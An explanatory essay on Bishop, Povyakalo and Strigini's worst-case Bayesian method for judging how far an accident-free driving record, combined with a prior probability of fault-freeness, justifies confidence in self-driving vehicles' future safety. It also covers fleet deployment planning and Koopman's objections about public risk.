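# Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini on inferring future safety from past safe operation

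## What an accident-free record can and cannot show

Engineers often put a new kind of system into service on a small scale, then expand its use once it has run for a while without an accident. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, ask how much confidence this practice can justify, using self-driving vehicles as their example. Suppose a vehicle has driven 1,000 kilometres without causing an accident. If its operator wants to be 90% confident that it will continue to cause none, how much further can it drive, 100 kilometres or another 1,000? They regard intuition as a poor guide to this question, so they calculate the answer.

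Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and Lorenzo Strigini wrote the paper at the Centre for Software Reliability of City, University of London; Bishop also worked for Adelard, a London company. The mathematics is older than its application to cars. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013), presented at the computer-safety conference SAFECOMP, showed how a belief that software contains no dangerous faults, together with a record of failure-free running, supports a prediction about its future. Strigini applied the idea to road vehicles in a January 2021 talk, *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*. That October, the three released a first version of the fleet calculations in a preprint, *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021). The 2022 paper, for the software-reliability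 symposium ISSRE, added worked examples.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini call the event they want to predict a *mishap*. This can mean a fatal accident, any accident, or a near miss such as a breach of the vehicle's safety limits. Safety engineers would rather include near misses, but often only serious accidents are recorded, so they may have to use the narrower meaning. A mishap counts only if it results from the design of the self-driving function, which excludes those caused by a burst tyre or another driver's recklessness. A *demand* is one unit of operation in which a mishap could happen, such as a trip or a kilometre. The *probability of failure per demand*, or pfd, is the chance that a single demand ends in a mishap. Its value is unknown, and the problem is to decide what to believe about it.

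Software can behave identically every time the same situation comes up, but its failures can still be treated as random because we don't know which situations a vehicle will meet or which of them will trigger a hidden design fault. Bishop and colleagues model driving as a series of independent demands with a constant probability of failure on demand (pfd). If the pfd is $q$, the chance of $n$ demands in a row without a mishap is $(1-q)^n$. Neighbouring kilometres share the same weather and traffic, so they are not really independent, but the authors consider the approximation tolerable when mishaps are rare. The assumption of a constant pfd is more fragile, since a software update or a new city can change the pfd.

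### Why zero accidents does not mean zero risk

The obvious estimate of a pfd, failures divided by demands, works for a system that fails occasionally. For the vehicle that has driven 1,000 kilometres without an accident, it gives zero, but that record does not prove that the vehicle cannot crash.

Classical statistics offers an upper bound instead. Take a candidate value for the pfd, say 0.003 per kilometre, which means a mishap every 333 kilometres on average. A car that bad would get through 1,000 kilometres without a mishap with probability $0.997^{1000}$, or about 5%. Any higher pfd would make the clean record rarer still. The statistician therefore states, with 95% confidence, that the pfd is at most 0.003. More generally, the number of clean demands needed to support a bound $p$ at that level of confidence is

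$$n = \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

This is a weak result for a thousand kilometres without a mishap. A car that has a mishap every 1,000 kilometres on average, which no regulator would want on the road, would still complete the test without one 37% of the time. As Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, the 95% describes how likely a bad car would have been to fail the test, not the probability that this car is a good one.

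### Requirements too strict to test

The rule of three over $p$ becomes a serious obstacle when $p$ is very small. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, called such requirements "ultra-high". A system can be far worse than the requirement and still pass any test its makers could feasibly run. In civil aviation, their leading example, regulators want a catastrophic failure to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the operating life of an aircraft type, which engineers translate into a probability of $10^{-9}$ or less per flight hour. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure from a single system, and each aircraft has many systems.

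Flight software with one catastrophic failure per million hours, a thousand times worse than the target, would pass a 10,000-hour test 99 times out of 100. That test is more than a year of continuous running, yet it would hardly distinguish this software from software that meets the target.

Littlewood and Strigini also express the limit as a formula. An observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees $t_0$ hours without a failure should give probability $t_0/(t_0+t)$ to another $t$ hours without one. The chance of lasting another $t_0$ hours is therefore one half, so an even chance of a billion failure-free hours requires a billion failure-free hours of testing, which is more than 100,000 years. For the vehicle with 1,000 failure-free kilometres, the same formula gives 90% confidence in the next 111. This is one answer to the opening question, but it depends on a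 particular way of representing ignorance mathematically, and another analyst could reasonably choose a different one.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stood by the earlier paper's basic message but objected to readers who had taken a fixed numerical limit from it. How much one can demonstrate depends on the system, the available evidence and the testing budget. Regulators handle this difficulty differently. According to Bishop and colleagues, Western aviation authorities ask for no statistical demonstration for design faults and accept evidence of good development practice. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for statistical testing as well, though usually for systems with less demanding targets.

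Cars have the same problem, because human drivers cause few deaths per mile. In the United States in 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation asked how far autonomous cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. The formula above gives 275 million miles, or twelve and a half years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Any death along the way would increase the distance required. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the human rate between about 1.1 and 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles from 2014 onwards. At the 2022 rate of 1.34, the cars would have to drive about 224 million miles.

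The number of accident-free miles needed depends on which kind of accident one counts. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so showing an injury rate as low as theirs takes only about 4 million miles without an injury.

People who worked on aircraft already knew all of this. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, regretted that the RAND study mentions neither Littlewood and Strigini nor the parallel work of Butler and Finelli at NASA, both published more than twenty years before it.

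### What prior belief adds

Before a vehicle goes on the road, its manufacturer already has evidence from design reviews, verification results and a great deal of simulated driving. Bayesian inference is the standard way to combine such knowledge with a driving record. The assessor describes the unknown pfd by a probability distribution, the *prior*. A clean record is less likely if the pfd is high, so it shifts probability from high values of the pfd to low ones. The updated distribution, the *posterior*, gives the probability that this car's pfd lies below some bound, which a classical confidence level does not.

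The prior is difficult to establish. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that people judge probabilities well when they make many predictions and soon learn the outcomes, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do, but an expert in critical software sees few systems and almost never learns their true probability of failure on demand. The common shortcut is to choose a mathematically convenient curve for the prior, which Strigini says makes engineers "pretend they know more than they do". This might do little harm when the data include many failures, but when they include none, the choice of curve can determine the conclusion.

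*Conservative Bayesian inference* (CBI), which the City group developed over many years, lets an assessor evaluate a claim without specifying a full prior distribution. The assessor states only beliefs that the evidence can support, such as "I am 80% sure that the pfd is below one in a thousand". Infinitely many priors fit such a statement. CBI uses the one that, combined with the operating record, gives the lowest confidence in the claim, and reports that confidence. Anyone who accepts the stated belief and the model of independent demands must then have at least that much confidence in the claim. Zhao and colleagues show, however, that the worst prior for one claim can give falsely reassuring answers about another. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) find that even an assessor who tries to use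 a log conservatively can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions if the log shows that a vehicle's classifier failed but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm.

Zhao and colleagues applied CBI to RAND's question and reduced the 275 million miles to 69 million. Their assessor starts with 90% confidence that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers. In the worst case, the remaining 10% falls on a fatality rate barely above the human one, which is the unsafe rate that a clean record is least able to rule out. The odds that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers therefore start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence. Driving 69 million miles without a fatality raises the odds by that much. If the assessor starts with only 10% confidence in the same goal, the odds start at 1 to 9 and the requirement rises to 476 million miles, well above RAND's.

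The saving is smaller than it looks, because anyone who accepts the 90% prior confidence already believes, with at least that probability, that the cars are as safe as human drivers. The 69 million miles add five percentage points, so nearly all the confidence comes from the prior. Zhao and colleagues hope to base the prior on simple safety subsystems that don't use machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. In the 2021 preprint, however, Bishop and colleagues expect few people to find such strong prior confidence believable, especially for functions that depend on machine learning.

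### Asking about the next stretch of road

Strigini and Povyakalo get around this problem by asking how likely a mishap is in the next stated amount of operation, such as the next thousand kilometres or a fleet's next year of service, rather than whether the pfd lies below some tiny bound. Bishop and colleagues argue that this was always the real question and that the pfd is a mathematical detail used in answering it. A regulator deciding whether a fleet may run for another year, or an insurer setting the premium, needs to know the probability of an accident in that year.

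The new question can have a useful answer sooner because it involves a lower standard of safety. A pfd of about one in 10,000 per kilometre is enough for a 90% chance of no mishap in 1,000 kilometres. If the mishap is a death, RAND's benchmark is about 15,000 times stricter.

It also takes full account of the possibility of *fault-freeness*, meaning that the system has no design fault that could cause a mishap in its intended use, so its pfd is exactly zero. A fault-free vehicle never has a mishap of this kind however far it goes, so the probability of safe operation over any distance is at least the probability of fault-freeness. Strigini and Povyakalo give the example of a system that will face 10,000 demands in its life. To be 90% sure that it will cause no accident, one could try to show that its pfd is at most one in 100,000, but a 90% probability of fault-freeness gives at least the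 same assurance. A prediction from a bound on the pfd ignores this possibility, because it treats the vehicle as being as bad as the bound allows. After 1,000 clean kilometres the classical bound was 0.003, and a car with that pfd would have only a 5% chance of another 1,000 clean kilometres.

An accident-free record, combined with a prior belief about the vehicle's safety, can justify confidence over a limited further distance. By the worst-case calculation of Bishop and colleagues, an assessor who gave the vehicle a 67% chance of being fault-free before it set out can, after 1,000 accident-free kilometres, have 90% confidence in another 1,000. With the same record and confidence level, a prior probability of 80% would extend the distance to 3,000 kilometres, and one of 26% would reduce it to 200. Strigini acknowledges that a strong guarantee for the whole lifetime of a vehicle model is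 still not possible, and that the manufacturer still risks being badly wrong.

How plausible such priors are depends on the vehicle, and Bishop and colleagues describe two extremes. *Type-A* vehicles are cars at the highest level of automation, for sale to millions of ordinary buyers and for use on unpredictable public roads. *Type-Z* vehicles work in small numbers at limited, well-understood tasks in controlled places, such as a self-moving crane in a factory, a heavy truck in an open-cast mine or a driverless metro train. Type-Z vehicles can also have extreme safety requirements, for instance if they carry dangerous material through a chemical plant. But in a simple environment, a simple safety monitor (a separate subsystem that watches for danger and can stop the vehicle) may be enough, and engineers may be able to verify it so thoroughly that a high probability of fault-freeness is credible.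 In city traffic, dangers are harder to recognise, and a car that braked at every doubt would be too slow to be useful. For type-A vehicles, Bishop and colleagues therefore do not expect substantial confidence in a pfd of zero, and rely on the weaker belief that the pfd is too small to matter during a short early period of operation.

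## How prior belief and a clean record combine

The worst-case calculation needs a single figure from the assessor, the prior probability $P_p$ that the vehicle is fault-free. If the vehicle has faults, its pfd is some unknown positive number.

Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, set out the reasoning behind this figure. Some of the people who approve critical software want statistics from realistic testing, while others want proofs, inspections and reviews that show the program to be correct. The statistics yield a failure rate and the proofs yield a degree of belief, and engineers had no common scale for them. Bertolino and Strigini related both to the probability of getting through $T$ demands without a failure:

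$$P(\text{no mishap in } T) = P_p + (1-P_p)\,P(\text{no mishap in } T \mid \text{faulty}).$$

The second term shrinks as $T$ grows but the first does not, so the chance of a clean run of any length is at least $P_p$. Bertolino and Strigini consider a critical system in a car model that sells a million units, each making 300 trips a year for ten years, or three billion trips in total. If the system failed once in a billion trips, a rate far lower than any test could confirm, it would have only a 5% chance of completing them all without a failure. If it had a 90% probability of being fault-free, that chance would be at least 90%.

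A high $P_p$ does not limit how dangerous the system would be if it did have a fault. Expensive development and verification can still leave a very dangerous fault. Bishop and colleagues cite the early Space Shuttle software, which had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 control system, which was certain to destroy the rocket. Operating experience is good at ruling out faults that cause failure this often.

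### The fault that is hardest to rule out

Suppose the vehicle has completed $T_{past}$ demands without a mishap and the assessor wants the probability $R$ that it will complete another $T_{fut}$. Bayes' theorem gives

$$R = \frac{P_p + (1-P_p)\,E\left[(1-q)^{T_{past}+T_{fut}}\right]}{P_p + (1-P_p)\,E\left[(1-q)^{T_{past}}\right]},$$

where $E$ is an average over the values that the pfd, $q$, might have if the vehicle is faulty. The denominator is the probability of the clean record, and the numerator is the probability of that record followed by a clean future. To take the averages one needs a full distribution for $q$, which nobody can justify. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore look for the distribution that makes $R$ as small as possible.

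It helps to begin with an assessor who somehow knows what the pfd would be if the vehicle were faulty. Take the vehicle with 1,000 clean kilometres and a $P_p$ of 67%:

| Pfd per km if faulty | Chance that a faulty vehicle survives the first 1,000 km | Probability of another clean 1,000 km, given the record |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.004% | over 99.9% |
| 0.003 | 5% | 98% |
| 0.0008 | 45% | 90% |
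| 0.0001 | 90% | 97% |
| 0.00001 | 99% | 99.7% |

A fault that causes frequent mishaps would almost certainly have caused one already, so the clean record nearly rules it out. A fault that rarely causes mishaps could well be present, but it is unlikely to cause one in the next 1,000 kilometres. The most troublesome pfd lies in between, at about one mishap every 1,250 kilometres. A vehicle with this pfd has a fair chance of completing the first 1,000 kilometres without a mishap, but is more likely than not to have one in the next 1,000.

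A real assessor would spread the remaining 33% over many possible values. Strigini and Povyakalo use Hölder's inequality to prove that this cannot produce a lower prediction than the worst single value does. By their lemma, replacing any spread of pfds with the one pfd that would have been equally likely to produce the clean record lowers the predicted chance of a clean future or leaves it unchanged. This is because a clean record makes the worse values in a spread less credible and the better ones more so, which improves the prediction, but it cannot do this when there is only one value. The worst prior therefore has just two points, with $P_p$ at zero and the remaining probability at the pfd that gives the lowest prediction.

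### How far the guarantee reaches

Strigini and Povyakalo show the resulting minimum as curves, and Bishop and colleagues tabulate it, but one can also derive it by hand. Let $y = (1-q)^{T_{past}}$ be the chance that a faulty vehicle would have survived the past period, and let $k = T_{fut}/T_{past}$. For the two-point prior,

$$R = \frac{P_p + (1-P_p)\,y^{k+1}}{P_p + (1-P_p)\,y}.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $y$ to zero gives the condition for the worst pfd,

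$$(k+1)\,P_p\,y^k + k\,(1-P_p)\,y^{k+1} = P_p,$$

and at that point $R$ is simply $(k+1)\,y^k$. When the future period is as long as the past one, $k = 1$, the condition is a quadratic equation and the guaranteed probability is

$$R = \frac{2\sqrt{P_p}}{1+\sqrt{P_p}}.$$

This is 0.83 for a $P_p$ of 0.5 and 0.97 for a $P_p$ of 0.9. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) prove a more general theorem for assessors who give probabilities to several ranges of the pfd. The theorem contains the same expression for the minimum.

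Only the ratio of future to past operation enters the formula. It makes no difference whether a demand is a trip or a kilometre, or whether the assessor extrapolates from a thousand kilometres to the next thousand or from a million to the next million. Bishop and colleagues therefore fix the confidence they require and ask for the largest $k$ that $P_p$ will support, which they call the *confidence extension coefficient*. Multiplying it by the past operation gives the *confidence horizon*, the amount of future operation for which the required probability of no mishap is guaranteed. Their table works backwards, from the horizon to the $P_p$ it needs:

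| Future operation as a multiple of past ($k$) | $P_p$ for 90% confidence | $P_p$ for 95% confidence | $P_p$ for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.0092 | 0.071 | 0.53 |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.5 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The hand-derived formula agrees with these entries. For 95% confidence at $k = 1$, for instance, it requires a $P_p$ of $(0.95/1.05)^2$, or 0.82.

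To predict over a distance a hundred times longer than the record with 95% confidence, an assessor needs prior confidence of almost exactly 95%. After 1,000 clean kilometres, the worst-case pfd for a prediction over the next 100,000 is about one mishap every 21,000 kilometres. A vehicle with that pfd has a 95% chance of completing the first 1,000 kilometres without a mishap, so the clean record is hardly evidence against it, yet it has about a 99% chance of a mishap in the next 100,000. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that long predictions depend almost wholly on the prior, and remark that their method "does not create evidence out of thin air".

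Predictions over fewer future demands need much less testing. Bertolino and Strigini give the example of a nuclear protection system that faces two demands a year for 30 years, or 60 in all. If it passed 1,500 realistic test demands, $k$ would be 0.04, and a 7% prior chance of fault-freeness would support 95% confidence that it would not fail in its working life. For the car system with three billion trips ahead of it, the same $k$ would take 75 billion test trips.

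### A prior that only looks cautious

Strigini and Povyakalo call the conservatism of a uniform distribution deceptive. Statisticians sometimes use this distribution to represent ignorance. For an assessor who doesn't know how bad a faulty system might be, it treats every pfd from zero to one as equally likely. This seems conservative because it implies that a faulty vehicle has a mishap on an average of half its demands.

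With a $P_p$ of 0.5, after 1,000 clean kilometres the uniform prior gives a 99.95% chance of another 1,000, while the worst-case prior guarantees a chance of at least 83%. With a $P_p$ of 0.1, the figures are 99.6% and 48%. Under the uniform prior, only one faulty vehicle in a thousand has a pfd below 0.001, so hardly any could have survived the test, and the assessor concludes that this vehicle must be fault-free. That conclusion depends on both the clean record and the assumption that subtle faults are very rare, for which the assessor had no evidence.

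Salako and Muhammad measure a similar effect without assigning any probability to fault-freeness. Under a uniform prior, 4,602 clean demands justify 99% confidence that the next 46 will also be clean. They then keep only the probabilities that this prior gives to three broad ranges of the pfd, and take the worst distribution that fits them. In one of their examples, the number of clean demands required rises to about 47,000. Strigini and Povyakalo say that an assessor who has good grounds for a particular distribution should use it. The worst case then shows how much of the prediction depends on that distribution.

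### One worst case for each question

The two-point prior is a device for finding the lowest probability of a given amount of failure-free future operation after a given failure-free record. It does not describe anyone's actual opinion. If either amount changes, the worst-case pfd changes too, and the assessor has to redo the calculation.

It is also a mistake to use the same prior to estimate other quantities. With a $P_p$ of 0.5 and $k = 1$, updating the two-point prior raises the probability of fault-freeness from 50% to 71%, but 71% is not a safe lower limit. If the vehicle had a fault that caused a mishap only once in a billion kilometres, the clean record would be almost no evidence against it, and the probability of fault-freeness would stay at about 50%. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand…*, point out that in the worst case even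 an infinite number of successful tests does not raise confidence in perfection.

The most pessimistic prior depends on the question being asked. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, an earlier paper by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, considers an expert who is fairly sure that a system's probability of failure on demand (pfd) lies below some bound. It looks for the worst probability of failure on the next demand, before any testing, given that belief. The most pessimistic prior puts the expert's remaining doubt on a pfd of one, which means the system always fails. Applied to a vehicle with a clean record, that prior would be wildly optimistic, because a single demand without failure rules out a pfd of one and so removes all the doubt.

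The guarantee also does not cover the model of driving, which assumes that demands are independent and that the probability of failure on demand is constant. Salako and Muhammad cite studies by Salako and Zhao in which small departures from independence significantly changed conservative results.

### Where the prior could come from

The method depends on $P_p$. Strigini and Povyakalo describe two arguments that might support a value for it. A company may have used the same process to build a series of similar products that all turned out to be fault-free. Or it may know from experience what share of faults its verification catches. If a program of a certain kind typically started with two dangerous faults, and verification had a 95% chance of catching each, there would be about a 90% chance that none was left.

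The past is also uncertain in both arguments. A product that has run for years without trouble may still contain a fault, and nobody can know what share of the faults verification caught without knowing how many there were. In *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018) worked out how much an assessor can conclude from a company's record when the only evidence is that its earlier products have not failed so far. In a simplified example, an assessor has a 5% doubt that at least nine in ten of the company's products are fault-free. Ten earlier products with 10,000 clean demands each reduce the doubt to 2.1%. Increasing the record of those ten products to a million clean demands each leaves the doubt at 2.1%, but 50 products with 10,000 each reduce it to 0.05%. The number of products matters far more than the length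 of each record, but they concede that a company is unlikely to have 50 comparable products.

That example assumes that every faulty product fails once in a thousand demands. When Zhao and colleagues drop this assumption and ask the assessor for only minimal prior beliefs, ten products with clean records raise the doubt from 5% to 5.7%. The clean records are equally consistent with a process that makes perfect products and one that makes very reliable products with rare faults, and the most cautious assessor favours the second. To learn anything useful, the assessor has to start with somewhat stronger beliefs, including a firm limit on how often the process produces faulty products that pass their tests.

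Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, proposed two ways to estimate what values the aviation software standard DO-178C might justify. One was to ask certifiers to imagine 100 systems that met a given group of the standard's objectives, and to estimate how many might ever fail because of the kind of flaw those objectives address. The other was to count how many such systems in service had never failed in that way. They thought both approaches had weaknesses but could produce a first estimate. Bertolino and Strigini had complained in 1998 that nobody was collecting the necessary statistics. In 2022 Bishop and colleagues still treat the amount of confidence that good development practice deserves as "a separate problem", and the values of $P_p$ in their examples are illustrations, not measurements.

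High values of $P_p$ are most believable for very simple programs. Bertolino and Strigini consider a value above 90% plausible for an exhaustively checked program of a few lines that compares a sensor reading with a threshold. This is why Bishop and colleagues base their hopes for type-Z vehicles on safety monitors. Detecting a fixed obstacle by lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) and braking if the vehicle approaches it too fast is, in principle, a simple function. Even then, $P_p$ could never be 100%, because the engineers may have misunderstood a hazard or made a verification error.

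Bishop and colleagues make no such claim for type-A vehicles, where a monitor doesn't make the statistical demonstration easier either. How much a monitor helps depends on which mistakes the particular vehicle makes, so the assessor has to test the vehicle and monitor together.

### When the pfd is small but not zero

For a car that steers by machine learning, the assessor can rely instead on a belief, held with probability $P_S$, that the pfd is below some small bound $q_S$. Bishop and colleagues call the car *effectively fault-free* if a pfd of $q_S$ would add almost no risk over the period in question, that is, if $(1-q_S)^{T_{fut}}$ is close to 1. The assessor can then use $P_S$ in place of $P_p$ with little error.

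In their example, a decision maker uses simulation, track tests and laboratory work to reach 80% confidence that the car has at most one mishap per 100 million kilometres. The table then gives a $k$ of 3 for 90% confidence. Over the first million kilometres of test driving, a car at the bound would have a 1% chance of a mishap, which is small compared with the 10% risk that the decision maker has accepted. A weaker belief would be enough for a shorter trial, since a car at a bound of one mishap per million kilometres would have the same 1% chance over 10,000 kilometres.

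The approximation fails as the distance grows, and there is then a limit to the reliability that the exact worst-case calculation can guarantee. Suppose the assessor chose a bound of $10^{-3}$. The most pessimistic prior puts all of $P_S$ at the bound and none below it, so no amount of clean driving can give a worst-case pfd lower than $10^{-3}$. Even after a billion clean demands, the calculation could not guarantee more than a 37% chance of completing the next 1,000 without failure. Bishop and colleagues call such a prediction "neither useful nor credible". They propose that developers keep gathering other evidence while the cars drive, such as more simulation and formal proofs of particular safety properties, to lower $q_S$, raise $P_S$ or describe the small values of the pfd in more detail. They leave open how well this would work.

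The ceiling exists only because the assessor has given zero probability to the system being exactly fault-free. According to the table, a $P_p$ of just under 1% is enough for 90% confidence in the next 1,000 kilometres after 25,000 clean ones, whatever the pfd might be if the system does have faults. Cutting $P_p$ to 0.1% raises the requirement only to about 41,000 clean kilometres. But if $P_p$ is zero and the assessor can offer no bound either, the guaranteed probability is zero after any number of clean kilometres. It is hard to say what evidence anyone would use to choose between a $P_p$ of zero and one of 0.1% for a neural network in city traffic.

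## Using the result to decide how fast to deploy

The confidence horizon is an amount of operation, such as a number of vehicle-months, but manufacturers and regulators plan in calendar time. The calendar time a horizon covers depends on how many vehicles are operating.

If the fleet stays the same size, the result covers a period of future operation $k$ times as long as the past operation. With a $k$ of 5, two months of safe operation at the start of a one-year pilot cover the remaining ten. With the same $k$, if a mine plans to run the same driverless trucks for 30 years, five years of safe operation would give enough confidence for the other 25.

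A growing fleet gets through the same horizon sooner. Bishop and colleagues work out the case of a factory that produces vehicles at a constant rate, where each vehicle starts work at once and does as much as the others. After $t$ years the number of vehicles is proportional to $t$, so their total operation is proportional to $t^2$. The horizon ends when total operation reaches $k+1$ times its present amount. If that takes another $h$ years, then

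$$\frac{(t+h)^2}{t^2} = k+1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad h = \left(\sqrt{k+1}-1\right)t.$$

After one clean year, the horizon in calendar time is as follows:

| $k$ | $P_p$ for 95% confidence | Constant fleet | Fleet growing at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 1 year | 0.41 years |
| 3 | 0.90 | 3 years | 1 year |
| 5 | 0.92 | 5 years | 1.45 years |
| 10 | 0.93 | 10 years | 2.32 years |
| 100 | 0.95 | 100 years | 9.05 years |

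The production rate cancels out as long as it stays constant, because a factory that works twice as fast doubles both past and future operation.

Many new services grow by a percentage each year instead. Bishop and colleagues don't treat this case, but the same reasoning applies. If a fleet doubles every year, its total operation soon doubles every year too, so the horizon is $\log_2(k+1)$ years. For a $k$ of 5, that is 2.6 years, however long the clean record becomes.

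A sudden rise in production shortens the horizon. Suppose $k$ is 5 and the manufacturer quadruples production after five years. The horizon falls from 7.2 years to 4.5 and takes three years to recover. If production only doubles, the horizon falls to 5.8 years. An assessor who knows about the fourfold rise in advance has to allow for it once the horizon extends past the date of the rise, after about two years. Much later, when old vehicles retire as fast as new ones arrive, the fleet size is constant again and the multiplier climbs back to $k$.

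### Two hypothetical fleets

Bishop and colleagues illustrate the method with two invented fleets. In the type-Z example, the assessor is 92% sure that the vehicles are fault-free and wants 95% confidence in no mishaps, so $k$ is 5. Five pilot vehicles run for 24 months and accumulate 120 vehicle-months, which is enough to support that confidence for another 600 vehicle-months. Five vehicles would take ten years to accumulate 600 vehicle-months, but the operator now adds ten vehicles a month, so the fleet will reach that total in 10 months.

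That may be too little time for decision makers to respond to what they learn. If the operator adds only three vehicles a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months, but the fleet has 41 vehicles at month 36 instead of 125.

The clean record eventually covers everything the fleet will ever do, and Bishop and colleagues say this happens early in the fleet's life. With their figures, it takes about 13 years, by which time about 1,300 vehicles are in use. The last of these would retire about 40 years after the pilot began.

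The type-A example continues the case of the decision maker who is 80% sure that a car is effectively fault-free and requires 90% confidence in no accidents, so $k$ is 3. Each test car drives 10,000 kilometres a month. One car completes a month without an accident, which justifies running three cars in the second month. After that month, the developer has four accident-free vehicle-months, enough to justify another 12, and runs nine cars in the third month. If the fleet then stays at nine cars, the 13 accident-free vehicle-months justify another 39, or 4.3 months of driving.

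A developer that always used its whole allowance would quadruple its total driving every month and pass 100 vehicle-months in the fifth month. Bishop and colleagues accept the approximation of effective fault-freeness only up to about 100 vehicle-months.

### The first month

The calculation in the type-A example starts after the first car has completed its month. Bishop and colleagues give no figure for that month, but their formula implies one. With no operating record, the worst case is a faulty car that is certain to have an accident immediately. The guaranteed probability of an accident-free first month is then 80%, so the method cannot justify deploying the first car if the decision maker requires 90%.

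Other evidence could raise the guarantee to 90%. The decision maker would need grounds for believing that even a faulty car has a 50% chance of getting through the month without an accident, which corresponds to about one accident every 14,000 kilometres. Track tests might support such a modest claim. A human safety driver could also reduce the danger, but any accidents the driver prevents must then count against the car.

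The 90% guarantee for each later month applies only if the car has completed the earlier months without an accident. At the start, the guaranteed chance of completing the whole test programme without an accident is just under 80%. This is higher than the 59% found by multiplying five 90% guarantees together. The chance does not keep falling with each stage, because a car that is effectively fault-free will almost certainly pass all of them, and no faulty car can be the worst case at every stage. In the worst case, the total risk of about 20% all falls in the first month.

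### Whether the public should bear that risk

Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety whom Bishop and colleagues thank for comments on their drafts, objects to this approach. In a December 2022 talk, *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance*, he argued that it exposes road users to undue risk. He criticised developers who use initial clean miles to justify driving more, and those who argue that their car is "probably perfect", as the City method does when it starts from a probability that the car is fault-free. He thought that releasing software updates in phases had the same problem. In his view, driving without a human on board is an unsafe way to find out whether a car is safe, and bootstrapping does not fix this. The figure for the first month supports him, since assurance is weakest when the first cars start driving on public roads.

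In slides for San Francisco's county transportation authority, Koopman (2023) listed as overstated the claim that 5 million miles of testing show a car to be safe. He wrote that proving it saves lives would take more than 100 million miles. By the City calculation, 5 million miles without a death and a $P_p$ of 67% would give 90% confidence in another 5 million without one. But at the 2022 death rate, average American drivers have about a 94% chance of driving 5 million miles without a death. A developer could therefore meet the 90% requirement without showing that its car is as safe as an average driver.

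Another claim on Koopman's list was that future safety gains justify taking chances now. He wants a policy of "do no harm" instead. The same issue came up in December 2025 on the System Safety Mailing List. Derek Jones, a software engineer, thought it silly of RAND to assume a fleet of only 100 cars. He calculated that 100,000 cars, driven for an hour on 250 days a year, would take 14 years to cover 8.8 billion miles, the distance RAND said was needed to measure a death rate precisely. Strigini replied that RAND had asked how to show that a car is safe enough for mass operation, not whether a car already in mass operation has proved safe. Jones's fleet would supply the evidence only by exposing the public to the risk in question. Strigini listed "the ethics of transferring risk between future and current users" among the matters still to discuss.

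The limits that Bishop and colleagues set on their method answer part of Koopman's objection. They think it can probably give assurance for the whole life of type-Z vehicles, but they claim only short-term assurance in early operation for type-A vehicles. They assume that nobody would start even a small trial without some prior confidence. Given that confidence, they regard gradual deployment as the only sure way to build evidence of sufficient safety. Their formulas let a decision maker limit the risk along the way. Strigini (2023) likewise presented incremental deployment as a way to contain the risk of a mishap across a whole fleet.

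This is a good answer for a crane in a factory, where engineers may be able to justify a high $P_p$. It is much weaker for a car in city traffic. If the 80% is wrong, the guarantee fails, and those who bear the consequences include pedestrians who never agreed to the trial. Strigini noted in the same slides that people may accept that "safe" means a low probability of accidents but are uneasy when that probability is itself uncertain. In the first month, nearly all of the 20% risk is this kind of uncertainty.

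Koopman suggested bootstrapping on the *safety case* instead, an approach he called only potentially better. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. As Bishop and colleagues describe it, Koopman and his co-authors would keep the case up to date by having developers track accidents and earlier warning signs, such as near misses, and use both to estimate the car's safety and correct weaknesses. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, takes the same approach.

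A developer who tracks near misses may find a fault before it hurts anyone. If the City calculation counts only accidents, its result won't reflect the fault until an accident has happened. But a regulator can't work out from a safety case alone how many cars to allow next month. Bishop and colleagues see their work as fitting Koopman's approach, and a confidence horizon could be one argument within a safety case.

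### After the first mishap

Koopman and Wagner (2020) remarked in the blog post *Positive Trust Balance for Self Driving Car Deployment* that every publicised incident erodes confidence in the self-driving industry. In the City calculation, a single mishap removes all of the assessor's confidence, because it shows that the car is not fault-free. Claiming only effective fault-freeness does not help, because although the assessor's 80% then covers every pfd from zero up to the bound, in the worst case all of that probability is at zero, which the mishap also rules out.

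Bishop and colleagues defend this severity for early operation. If a car is supposed to have less than one serious accident per 100 million kilometres, an accident in the first 100,000 is a very strong warning sign, because a car that barely met the requirement would have only a 0.1% chance of one so soon.

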